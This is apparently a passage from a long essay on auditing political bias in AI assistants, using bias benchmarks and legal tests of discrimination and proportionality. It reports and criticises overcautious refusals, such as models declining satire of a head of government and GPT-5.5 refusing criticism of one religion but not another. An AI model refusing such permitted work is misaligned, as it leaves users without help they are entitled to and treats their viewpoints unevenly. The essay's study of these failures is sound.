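| Model | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency | Average |
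|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 95.1% | 61.5% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 40.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.8% | 33.2% | 56.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 51.6% | 20.9% | 36.3% |

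Claude Opus 4.7 gets 39.3% for sentiment here but 90% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which the same researchers also ran. The two tests use different pairs and define equality differently, so neither number alone measures the model's bias. Scores also depend on wording. Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when asked to "argue that" something is good or bad, but 38.9% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it is. That difference seems defensible, since the first prompt calls for advocacy and the second requires the assistant to assert a verdict.

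Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment score from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed. The instructions seem to have made the model's responses more symmetrical by making them more cautious.

Phan and colleagues tried to improve both scores at once by training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts asked how good or bad some left-wing or right-wing position was, and the model earned more reward the more directly it helped. The other half were neutral requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. A judge placed the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing text) to 5 (like the right-wing text), and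 also rated its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward was the product of two numbers:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance is worth 4 points at the midpoint of the scale, 2 points one step away and 1 point at either end. Helpfulness is worth 3 points for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken answer. The reward is the product of the two scores, so balance alone can't produce a high reward. A balanced, substantive answer earns 12, a slightly slanted but substantive one earns 6, and a perfectly balanced but fence-sitting one earns 4.

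The trained model beat every larger model in the table, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%. Three other judge models also ranked it first, although the strictest gave it only 45.2% for sentiment. The method's weakness is that it defines "balanced" as halfway between two texts written by Gemini. If one text is more extreme than the other, the trained model learns a skewed idea of balance. The researchers tested four models as possible writers of these texts and found GPT-5.5 unsuitable because more than half of its left-wing and right-wing texts were hard to tell apart.

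### Judging answers without a pair

OpenAI avoids the search for matching subjects by grading one answer at a time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader model gives each answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

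- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and strongly worded liberal questions produced more of it than conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to users showed signs of political bias. That estimate includes responses to nonpolitical requests, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

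This design can catch a bad answer to a question that has no natural opposite. It still relies on comparison, because OpenAI wrote reference answers to guide and check the grader, and those answers reflect the company's own view of objectivity. It can also miss a pattern across answers that are each reasonable on their own.

Countries with many parties need another approach, since eight parties make 28 pairs. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, classified the position each text took and compared it with the parties' own positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, reports that the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party, with Grok departing from this pattern most clearly on migration, crime and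 gender. However, a model in the middle is still closer to some parties than to others.

### Four difficult pairs

Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. Both served two terms as president and became heroes to their parties, so asking for a flattering poem about each looks like a fair test. Requests for criticism are harder to compare because Reagan left office in 1989, and historians have had decades to study his archives and the Iran-Contra affair. George W. Bush is closer to Obama in time, but pairing them would mean comparing criticism of the Iraq war with whatever criticism Obama attracts. Changing the pair could therefore change the measured bias considerably, even if the assistant stayed the same. Phan and colleagues also pair Donald Trump with Bernie Sanders, who has never been president and so has no presidential decisions to criticise.

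Islam and Christianity are more comparable for some requests than for others. The researchers classify Islam as "left-coded", which reflects American political alliances and would make little sense to a secular leftist in Turkey. But the two religions are plainly comparable as bodies of doctrine, each with a long history and about two billion followers. Asked for criticism, GPT-5.5 listed ten charges against Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". By its own stated rule, it should have declined both requests or neither. If the request had been for jokes about the religions' followers, Muslims' position as a small minority in the United States could have been a reason to treat the two differently, though not obviously a sufficient one.

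Elbouanani and colleagues measured how similarly language models treated individual politicians and found two blocks, roughly leaders of liberal democracies and leaders with authoritarian leanings. Such a difference is an error in a test of reading comprehension. It is appropriate when a user asks why voters chose Emmanuel Macron or Kim Jong Un, because voters did elect Macron, while the question about Kim has a false premise. The two men are comparable again when a user requests a satirical poem, since both hold great power and the lack of an election is hardly a reason to shield Kim from satire.

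A criminal conviction is relevant to a question about a leader's honesty but not to one about her tax plan. Convictions are also an unstable basis for deciding which leaders are comparable. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva went to prison for corruption in 2018, but Brazil's Supreme Court annulled his convictions in 2021. In 2025 it convicted his rival, Jair Bolsonaro, of plotting a coup. A rule against comparing convicted leaders would have excluded first Lula and then Bolsonaro. Under such a rule, a government could also remove its opponents from the comparison by prosecuting them. Russian courts, for example, convicted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny of embezzlement in a case that the European Court of Human Rights later found arbitrary.

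### How the pair decides the argument

In each of these cases, the auditor has to decide whether a difference between two actors is relevant to the request, which is the same point the developer would raise in its defence. If the auditor decides that Bolsonaro's conviction makes him not comparable to Lula, a harsher profile of Bolsonaro doesn't count as differential treatment, and the developer has nothing to explain. If the auditor keeps the pair, the developer must show that the conviction accounts for the harsher profile. The American legal scholar Peter Westen made the general point in 1982 that the rule of treating like cases alike is empty until some other standard determines which cases are alike.

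That is an argument for matching loosely. The strict test in *Lewis* ended the comparison before the city had to give its reasons, whereas the looser test in *Coleman* let the differences between the cases be argued openly. Loose matching will produce more false alarms, but an AI company only has to explain those, whereas nobody can check a pair that the auditor dropped without recording it.

Loose matching is also risky if auditors treat every difference in a model's answers as a fault. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has made this mistake with demographic groups. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) gives examples of the result: Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women,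 and Gemini wrongly advised that a synagogue hiring a rabbi must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants alike.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Their "difference awareness" score is the share of the first half that a model gets right. A second score, "contextual awareness", falls when a model distinguishes between groups it should treat the same. If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 700 of the first 1,000 questions but also distinguishes them in 300 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 700/1,000, or 0.7, and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 300), also 0.7. Guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

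GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these tests. Among the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made things worse. Some that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them in the wrong places as well.

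None of the questions concerned political parties, but the lesson also applies to factual questions about politics. If an assistant is asked which of two leaders has a criminal conviction, it should not answer "both" or "neither" for the sake of balance.

It carries over less well to values, as the benchmark itself illustrates. Four of its eight sets are what the researchers call normative, meaning that the correct answer depends on a value judgement. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black or white Americans into a particular occupation, and the answer scored as correct is "Black Americans". That is a defensible position on affirmative action, but it is also one side of a long-running American political dispute. A model that gave the other side's answer, "neither", would lose marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people with different values may want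 different questions, and that it is hard to tell when groups should receive different treatment.

Critics of difference awareness can fairly reply that such discretion lets bias back in. Whoever decides which differences matter can excuse any gap in treatment by finding a relevant difference, or create a gap by overlooking one. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* makes a similar point about design in general, where people make countless choices about data and responses, each of which can introduce bias. Identical treatment leaves the auditor less discretion but does not remove it, since someone still chose to pair Reagan with Obama and Sanders with Trump.

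Auditors can limit their own discretion by publishing their pairs, and the features that make each pair comparable, before they see any answers. They can also test each politician against several others. If an assistant is gentler with Obama than with each of Reagan, Bush and Trump, a single bad match is unlikely to be the reason. Anthropic and Phan et al. have both released their pairs, so anyone who objects to comparing Trump with Sanders can rerun the test with another president in Sanders's place.

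## The tests that can justify a difference

An auditor who finds a repeatable gap between responses to comparable requests has shown differential treatment, but the developer may still have a good reason for it. Anti-discrimination law accepts reasons much more readily for disparate impact than for disparate treatment. Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lets an employer defend a neutral test that excludes more women than men by showing that the business needs it. The same statute expressly rules out that defence for intentional discrimination. A shop would break the law by hiring only men, even if it could prove that customers spend more when men serve them.

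The asymmetry makes sense because neutral rules with unequal effects are common, and many are sensible. In the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), Lady Hale gave the example of fitness standards for firefighters and wrote that there was "no shame" in having to justify such a rule. An employer who rejects someone for being a woman has far fewer ways to justify the decision.

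### Narrow exceptions for disparate treatment

The main exception for private employers is what American law calls a bona fide occupational qualification. It allows an employer to select by sex, religion or national origin when the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it, but never by race or colour. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Bona Fide Occupational Qualification (BFOQ)* (2016) gives the examples of a congregation choosing a spiritual leader of its own faith and a women's gym hiring women as locker-room attendants.

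Courts ask whether the essence of the business depends on the characteristic. Pan American World Airways hired only women as cabin crew and argued that they were better at calming nervous passengers. In *Diaz v. Pan American* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the essence of an airline's business was to transport people safely, and that hiring men would not undermine it. Britain's equivalent, the occupational requirement, can cover race, so a theatre may look for a Black actor to play Othello. Employers must show that the requirement is proportionate.

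American governments face a different test, strict scrutiny, when they classify people by race or restrict speech because of its content. They must prove that they have a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored to it. In speech cases, narrow tailoring usually requires proof that no less restrictive measure would work.

Few measures survive strict scrutiny. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions, the Supreme Court said that its precedents outside higher education had identified only two compelling interests that could justify government action based on race. These were remedying specific instances of illegal discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), a speech case, the Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling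 place, largely because of a long history of voter intimidation and fraud.

### Business necessity and the burden of proof

The outcome of a disparate-impact case often depends on who has to prove what. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers suing it then had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate. Congress reversed this in 1991, so the employer must now persuade the court of its justification, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

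The worker must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This last step may matter most for AI. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports that some scholars worry companies will easily prove business necessity, because a model is designed to predict something the business legitimately wants to know. Likewise, a filter trained to minimise complaints will be very good at doing so. That is a reason to ask whether minimising complaints justifies the refusals, and whether another filter could achieve the same goal with fewer refusals.

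### Proportionality in Europe

European courts ask similar questions but require the employer to prove more. Bilka, a German department store, denied its company pension to part-time workers unless they had worked full time for 15 years. Most part-timers were women. The store said it wanted to employ as few part-timers as possible. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that this aim could justify the exclusion only if the store showed that its policy met a "real need" and that the means were appropriate and necessary.

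"Appropriate" and "necessary" are separate requirements, as the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) illustrates. Mr Homer was in his sixties and gave legal advice to police forces when his employer reserved its top grade for people with law degrees. He would have needed at least four years to get one, and he was due to retire in less than three.

The employer wanted to recruit and retain good staff, which everyone accepted as a legitimate aim. But a prospect of promotion that attracts new graduates may do nothing to retain an adviser who joined under the old rules, so the degree requirement could be appropriate only for recruitment. Even if it helped with both, it could go further than necessary, since employers often exempt existing staff from new requirements. The court sent the case back because the tribunal had treated "appropriate" and "necessary"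 as interchangeable.

The American and British tests differ most over alternatives:

| What someone must prove | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The practice burdens one group more | Worker | Worker |
| The practice serves a real need | Employer | Employer |
| No less harmful practice would do | Worker must show that one exists | Employer must show that none would, if someone suggests one or one is obvious |

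Human rights law has a more elaborate version of the test. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013) produced four questions that British judges now use, here in plainer words:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
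2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without an unacceptable loss?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh what the measure contributes to the aim?

Lord Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, explains that the fourth question is essential because the first three start from the measure's purpose, and only the fourth takes full account of how badly the measure hurts people. Answering it also means weighing how much the measure contributes to its purpose, so a government cannot defend a nearly useless restriction by pointing to the importance of national security.

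Bank Mellat won by five votes to four. The majority found that any bank with access to London's markets posed the same risk, and that singling out this one was arbitrary. Reed, who had formulated the four questions, dissented because he thought the Treasury had good reasons for its choice.

### Subjects and viewpoints

Employment cases rarely depend on what anyone said, but an assistant's whole output is text. American free-speech law is therefore also useful, because it distinguishes restricting a subject from restricting a viewpoint.

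The city of Shaker Heights, Ohio, sold advertising space on its public transport but refused all political advertisements. Harry Lehman, a candidate for the state legislature, sued, and in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the policy. The University of Virginia paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Court ruled against the university because other students could use its money to discuss the same questions from a secular point of view.

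Restricting a viewpoint is more suspect than restricting a subject because it can settle an argument by removing one side. Shaker Heights applied its policy to Lehman's opponents as well as Lehman, so the city could not easily have used it to help one of them. A rule against one side's case is also hard to explain except by hostility to that side. Still, subject restrictions can be partisan in practice, as when a ban on discussing unemployment helps a government under which unemployment has risen.

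Some rules are hard to classify as restrictions on subject or viewpoint. A law in Washington, D.C., banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring that embassy's government into disrepute. This looks like a restriction on viewpoint because it covered criticism but not praise. The lead opinion in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) called it a restriction on subject because the forbidden opinions depended on each foreign government's policies, not on what American officials preferred. The Court still struck the law down because Congress had already shown that a narrower ban on intimidating and harassing diplomats could protect them.

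An assistant that declines to write any poems about politicians resembles Shaker Heights, while one that praises a leader on request but won't criticise him is closer to Virginia.

### Which test fits which rule

A developer's rule that names a political actor or viewpoint should be allowed only under a narrow exception, as disparate treatment is under Title VII. A rule such as "Write no jokes about the Green leader" would fail even if it reduced complaints, because Title VII excludes business reasons such as sparing the company trouble.

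An exception modelled on the occupational requirement would cover a party that deploys an assistant to explain its own manifesto, because speaking for the party is essential to that job, just as sharing the congregation's faith is essential to a minister's. The exception would not cover a general-purpose assistant, since its job is not to speak for a party.

Another exception would cover the repair of a known fault, such as an instruction that names a president because the model keeps refusing to write about him. Under American discrimination law, even a correction can be legally suspect if it relies on the protected characteristic. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) describes a hypothetical social network whose system shows women advertisements for lower-paid jobs because women have clicked on them more often. The most effective correction uses gender in the model, but the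 network's lawyers say the law prohibits this. No comparable rule prevents a developer from naming a politician in a repair, but the instruction should identify the fault and be removed once the model no longer has it.

A general rule with uneven effects, such as a ban on insults that blocks more requests about one party, needs only to be proportionate. The auditor would have to show a repeatable gap between comparable requests, but would not have to explain it. *Essop* supports this approach. Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference.

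The developer would then have to justify the rule. It should also have to prove that the obvious alternatives fail, as in Britain, because it can run its model under five different policies in an afternoon and outsiders usually can't. Good evidence would include:

- a statement of the rule's aim, written before anyone complained
- records of the harm that the rule is meant to prevent
- test results for the rule and its alternatives, on the same requests
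- refusal rates for each side, including refusals of harmless requests

A developer's sincere belief in its rule would not be enough to justify it. *Homer* repeats the established principle that a tribunal must itself weigh the employer's needs, even if a reasonable employer might have thought the rule justified. Judges give ministers more latitude, partly because ministers have democratic responsibility for matters such as foreign policy. A developer may know more than anyone about its model, but it has no democratic responsibility for deciding how much satire a country should have.

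### An invented case: the head of government

Suppose an assistant follows the rule "Do not write in the first person as a sitting head of government." A comedian asks for a satirical monologue in which the prime minister defends the country's potholes. The assistant refuses, but it writes the same monologue for the leader of the opposition, so the rule restricts satire of whoever governs.

The choice of test depends on whether the rule is general or a disguised way of naming someone. It seems fair to treat it as general, provided that the developer applies it in every country and keeps it when governments change. The protection passes to the prime minister's rival if he wins the next election, and it already covers leaders of all political views abroad. The rule does resemble the pension age in *James*, which stood in for sex, because only one person in each country fits the description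 at any one time. If the developer had introduced it for one country in the week that a friendly leader took office, the rule should have to meet the stricter test.

The rule also looks like a restriction on subject, since it forbids flattering monologues as well as mocking ones, but it restricts satirists more than admirers. An admirer can easily praise the prime minister in the third person, while a satirist loses one of the oldest comic forms. Proportionality is therefore the right test. If an auditor found that a model wrote 0 of 100 monologues for the prime minister and 96 of 100 for her rival, that difference would be enough to require an explanation.

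**Is the aim important enough?** The developer says it wants to prevent fake statements that people could mistake for real ones, such as an announcement that the banks will close tomorrow. This aim is legitimate, and past hoaxes would be evidence that it is important. The rule would fail this test if internal messages showed that the company wanted to avoid annoying governments.

**Is the rule connected to the aim?** The rule stops some fakes, but the assistant will still write a false news report that the prime minister has closed the banks. A rational connection does not have to be perfect, but *Bank Mellat* raises a harder problem. The developer must explain why the rule protects only one office when a fake statement by the finance minister or the head of the central bank could also start a run on the banks. It could answer that the head of government speaks on the widest range of emergencies,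 from war to evacuation. The rule narrowly passes this test.

**Would something less intrusive work?** The developer tests four policies on 1,000 first-person requests about heads of government. Reviewers have judged that 900 would produce obvious satire and 100 would produce text that could deceive people. All the figures are invented:

| Policy | Deceptive texts prevented | Satires refused |
|---|---|---|
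| Refuse everything in the first person | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
| Write everything, but label it as satire | 30 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Refuse only realistic statements | 85 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| Refuse everything, for all politicians | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900, plus satires of other politicians |

Labels barely hinder satirists, but anyone who wants to deceive people can delete them, so labelling alone falls too far short of the aim. Refusing only realistic statements achieves most of it. Whether 85 is close enough to 100 is a matter of judgement, and a cautious developer could decide it isn't and keep the original rule.

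Extending the refusal to all politicians would treat government and opposition alike, but it would not help the comedian. Equality law sometimes permits equalizing treatment by withdrawing a benefit from everyone. After federal courts declared racial segregation in the public facilities of Jackson, Mississippi, unconstitutional, the city stopped running swimming pools for anyone, and the Supreme Court let it do so in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The wider ban is harder to justify under the four questions, because it blocks more satire and, judged by the developer's stated aim, prevents no more deception. The assistant would also have to decide whether, for example, a television host who is thinking of running for office counts as a politician.

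**Does the harm outweigh the contribution?** Compared with refusing only realistic statements, the original rule prevents 15 more deceptive texts but blocks 855 more satires, or 57 for each additional deceptive text prevented. It probably prevents even less deception than this, because anybody can type a three-sentence fake announcement without an assistant. On these figures the rule fails the test, and the developer should refuse only realistic statements and perhaps label the rest.

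Different evidence could reverse the result. If the assistant produced audio in the prime minister's voice, reviewers might find that listeners mistook half the satires for real recordings, and the narrower policy would then prevent much less. But the developer could not settle the matter by exempting only satire of the prime minister whose satirists complained. *Homer* requires any exception to cover everyone the rule disadvantages, which here means satirists of every head of government.

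### Objections to borrowing the tests

The example seems clear-cut partly because its numbers are invented, but a company could choose real ones almost as freely. It could define "deceptive" broadly, count only the satires it considers funny, and conclude that its rule was proportionate. Lord Leggatt made a related complaint about judges in *Shvidler*, a 2025 case in which the UK Supreme Court upheld sanctions that froze a businessman's assets after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025), he argued that "fair balance" falsely implies a common scale for measuring public benefits against wrongs to an individual. He also objected to letting the government judge whether it had struck the balance properly.

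The commentary describes him as somewhat unfair to the majority, which said that courts must make their own assessment. His warning applies more directly to AI companies, which usually judge their own rules without review by a court. Judges can also disagree when they apply the same four questions. Leggatt thought the government's case against the businessman failed the second question, while his four colleagues thought it passed all of them.

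A structured test does make rationalisation easier to catch. In *Bank Mellat*, the majority criticised the Treasury partly because its justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. Critics can make the same comparison if a developer publishes its reasons and test results before a dispute begins. If the developer keeps them private, critics have little reason to trust its balancing.

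Another objection is that strict scrutiny and the *Bank Mellat* questions restrain governments, not private firms. Governments can freeze assets and imprison people, whereas a satirist refused by one AI assistant can use another. American companies also have free-speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not override social media companies' choices about what to show in their feeds merely to improve the ideological balance.

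This is a good argument against treating the tests as legal duties for developers, but a weaker one against using them as a standard of criticism. Bilka was a private shop, and its commercial needs counted in its favour once it could prove them. A developer should likewise be able to cite costs that a government could not, such as reviewing borderline requests by hand. How much more it owes the public depends on how many people rely on its assistant and how easily they can switch to another.

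A rule for treating requests differently can be justified in advance and then applied to each request, as employers justify an entrance test and then give it to every applicant. A model that answers in seconds cannot take evidence on whether a comedian's monologue about potholes is proportionate, and if it weighed everything afresh each time, it might give two comedians opposite answers to the same request.

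Developers can do the same with policies before release. Reed stresses that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases. He cites *Animal Defenders International* (2013), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The ban had stopped an animal welfare group from broadcasting an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The judges gave weight to how carefully Parliament had examined the ban and its alternatives beforehand, so a good review before release can make a rule easier to defend as well as improve it.

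A review of written policies will miss refusals nobody wrote down, such as those a model learns from its raters. The developer can find some of these by testing the finished model and treating any stable pattern as if it were a policy. Others will appear only once people use the model. *Essop* advises employers to monitor the effects of their practices and look for changes that would remove an unequal impact while still achieving the aim.

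A developer that promises to fix the problem in its next model would still have to justify the difference in the meantime. In a case the court decided together with *Essop*, the Prison Service's pay scale left Muslim chaplains earning less on average than Christian ones, because the service had only begun to employ Muslims on salaries in 2002. The service was gradually shortening the scale, but the court said that an employer in the middle of such a reform must consider whether it could remove the disadvantage sooner. Likewise, a developer that plans to retrain its model in six months should consider whether a one-line instruction would stop the refusals today.

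## Political opinion as a protected characteristic, and users with different politics

Discrimination law mostly protects people who want something from the organisation they accuse, such as a job, a flat or entry to a swimming pool. A user who asks an assistant a question is in much the same position as Peter James at the pool. The politician she asks about is in a different position, because he has not applied for anything and the company that runs the assistant neither employs nor serves him when its model writes a poem mocking him. He may be able to sue for defamation if the poem contains damaging lies, but he has no claim under discrimination law, even if the assistant writes more kindly about his rival.

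Comparators and proportionality can help an auditor judge whether an assistant treats two leaders fairly. The main gap in the legal analogy is that the developer owes that fairness mainly to the people who read the answers and may vote based on them, rather than to the leaders. Users fit the analogy far better, at least where the law treats political opinion as it treats race or sex, which it often doesn't.

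### Where the law protects political opinion

Human rights treaties list political opinion among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, requires states to prohibit discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion and "political or other opinion". Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar list, but it prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as free expression. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists political opinion, and it binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

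These provisions bind governments. A private company generally has to follow them only where a government has turned them into ordinary law, and governments have done so selectively. The EU's main directive on job discrimination, from 2000, covers religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not political opinion.

British law had a similar omission, and Arthur Redfearn lost his case in the British courts because of it. He drove disabled passengers around Bradford for the company Serco, and his supervisor, who was of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award. In June 2004 he won a council seat for the British National Party, which then admitted only white members. Serco dismissed him two weeks later, citing the anxiety of its passengers, most of whom were Asian, and the risk to its contract with the city. Redfearn had worked there for less than a year, too short a time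 to claim unfair dismissal. That minimum did not apply to employees dismissed because of race, sex or religion, so he claimed race discrimination. The Court of Appeal said his real complaint was of political discrimination, "which falls outside the anti-discrimination laws".

In *Case of Redfearn v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated Redfearn's freedom of association, by a vote of four to three according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Human rights victory for BNP bus driver* (2012). New Law Journal's *Human rights—Freedom of association—Employment* (2012) explains that Britain could either exempt political dismissals from the one-year rule or create a separate claim. Parliament chose the exemption in 2013. The exemption lets employees ask a tribunal whether a political dismissal was fair, but it does not ban political discrimination.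 As the trade-union law firm Thompsons points out, the Equality Act still does not cover political affiliation as such.

The Act does protect "religion or belief", and that can include some political convictions. Courts decide which ones by a test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which a property company's head of sustainability said he had lost his job over his views on climate change. A belief qualifies if:

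- the person genuinely holds it
- it is more than an opinion based on the information currently available
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life
- it is cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights

The judge suggested that a philosophy such as socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify, but that support for a party might not. The Equality Act covers services as well as jobs, so a committed British socialist might have a claim against the provider of an assistant that served her worse because of her socialism. Someone who votes Labour out of habit probably would not have a claim.

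In the United States, Title VII does not mention political opinion, but some state and local laws offer protections. California forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Washington, D.C., protects political affiliation and Seattle protects political ideology, and both laws apply to employers and to businesses open to the public. In *Freedom Watch v. Google* (2020), a conservative group sued Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple under the D.C. law, accusing them of suppressing conservative views. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because it read the law as covering only physical places, a reading that would also have excluded an AI assistant.

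American public employees can rely on the Constitution, and their cases have produced a useful test of when an employer may consider party affiliation. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against a Democrat who, as the new public defender of Rockland County, New York, had tried to dismiss two assistants for being Republicans. The Court held that a public employer must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively, and that defending people accused of crimes does not depend on it. It said that a governor may want speechwriters who share his politics, but that party has no bearing on how well someone coaches football.

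The same question applies to how an assistant treats its users. A user's party matters if she wants help with a speech to her local party branch, but not if she wants to know when the polls close.

### Refusing a message or refusing a customer

Northern Ireland is one of the few places where the law forbids businesses to discriminate against customers because of their political opinions. The best-known case under that law is the UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). In May 2014 Gareth Lee ordered a cake from a Belfast bakery for an event marking the end of anti-homophobia week. It was to have a picture of Bert and Ernie and the words "Support Gay Marriage". The owners, Mr and Mrs McArthur, are Christians who believe that only a man and a woman can marry. They cancelled the order and refunded Lee. A county court judge found discrimination on grounds of sexual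 orientation, religious belief and political opinion, and awarded Lee £500.

All five Supreme Court judges sided with the bakery. It would have sold Lee a cake without the slogan, and it would have refused the slogan to a heterosexual customer, so the objection was "to the message, not the messenger". The claim of discrimination based on political opinion was harder to decide, because someone who orders a political slogan usually agrees with it. Lady Hale accepted that the message and the customer's opinion were arguably inseparable. She relied instead on the bakers' freedom of expression, which includes a right "not to express an opinion which one does not hold" (quoted in New Law Journal). But she said the bakers could not have refused to serve Lee because he was gay or because he supported gay marriage. Corey Stoughton (2018), then acting director of the campaign group Liberty, argued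 in *Case Comment* that the decision should not stop people from challenging a refusal to serve them because of their sexual orientation.

If an assistant writes a slogan for users who seem liberal but declines to write the same slogan for users who seem conservative, it is treating users differently because of their apparent politics. If it declines for everyone, the refusal is based on the message, not the user. An auditor can tell which is happening by keeping the request fixed and changing what the assistant knows about the user.

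An assistant can pass that test and still not be even-handed. The county court judge had compared Lee with an imaginary customer who wanted a cake supporting heterosexual marriage. The bakery's lawyer objected that this compared messages, when the law requires a comparison between people, and Lady Hale found his points powerful. But auditors who use paired prompts do compare opposite messages. A bakery that ices slogans for one side of a referendum and refuses the other side's has plainly taken a side, even if it refuses them whoever orders and so does not discriminate between customers in the *Ashers* sense.

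Developers would also struggle to use the bakers' defence. The McArthurs ran a family business, and the slogan conflicted with their sincere beliefs. A company whose assistant writes speeches for every party is not expressing its own convictions in any of them. To claim a right not to express opinions it does not hold, the company would have to say which opinions it does hold, and most developers want to avoid doing that.

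### Is political opinion like race or religion?

The argument for treating users' politics like their race or religion is roughly that political opinion is part of a person's identity, that people suffer when those with power over them dislike their politics, and that a user's politics has no bearing on whether she deserves a good answer. If all this is true, an assistant that serves her worse because of her politics wrongs her in much the same way as one that serves her worse because of her faith.

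The usual objection to the premise about identity is that people choose their opinions. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, replies that political orientation seems to be partly biological, and that race and gender may in some cases be a matter of choice. The comparison with religion is a stronger reply. People can change or leave their religion, but the law still protects them, because nobody should have to give up a conviction that organises their life to get a job or a hotel room. That reasoning applies better to a lifelong pacifist than to someone with a mild preference about parking charges. *Grainger* makes roughly this distinction, but a developer could hardly apply it to each user, and protecting the opinion about parking as well adds little burden.

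Peters, a philosopher, has better evidence on vulnerability. He describes an experiment by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood in which Americans awarded a scholarship to one of two students based on their CVs. Most participants chose the student who shared their party, even when the other had higher grades, and party swayed them more than race did. Peters thinks this happens because democracies tolerate open hostility between political opponents more than they tolerate racism or sexism, and that this hostility then affects hiring and grading. Algorithms trained on such decisions can inherit the bias, and their developers are less likely to look for it.

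Supporters of a large party are still not vulnerable in the way that racial minorities have been, because their party may win the next election and write the laws. Supporters of small parties have less protection, and dissidents under an authoritarian government have almost none. Keeping quiet about politics also protects people less than it once did. Peters cites a study in which facial recognition software, shown a liberal and a conservative face, correctly identified the liberal 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges. An AI assistant can usually infer a user's politics without seeing their face, because users tell it so much about themselves.

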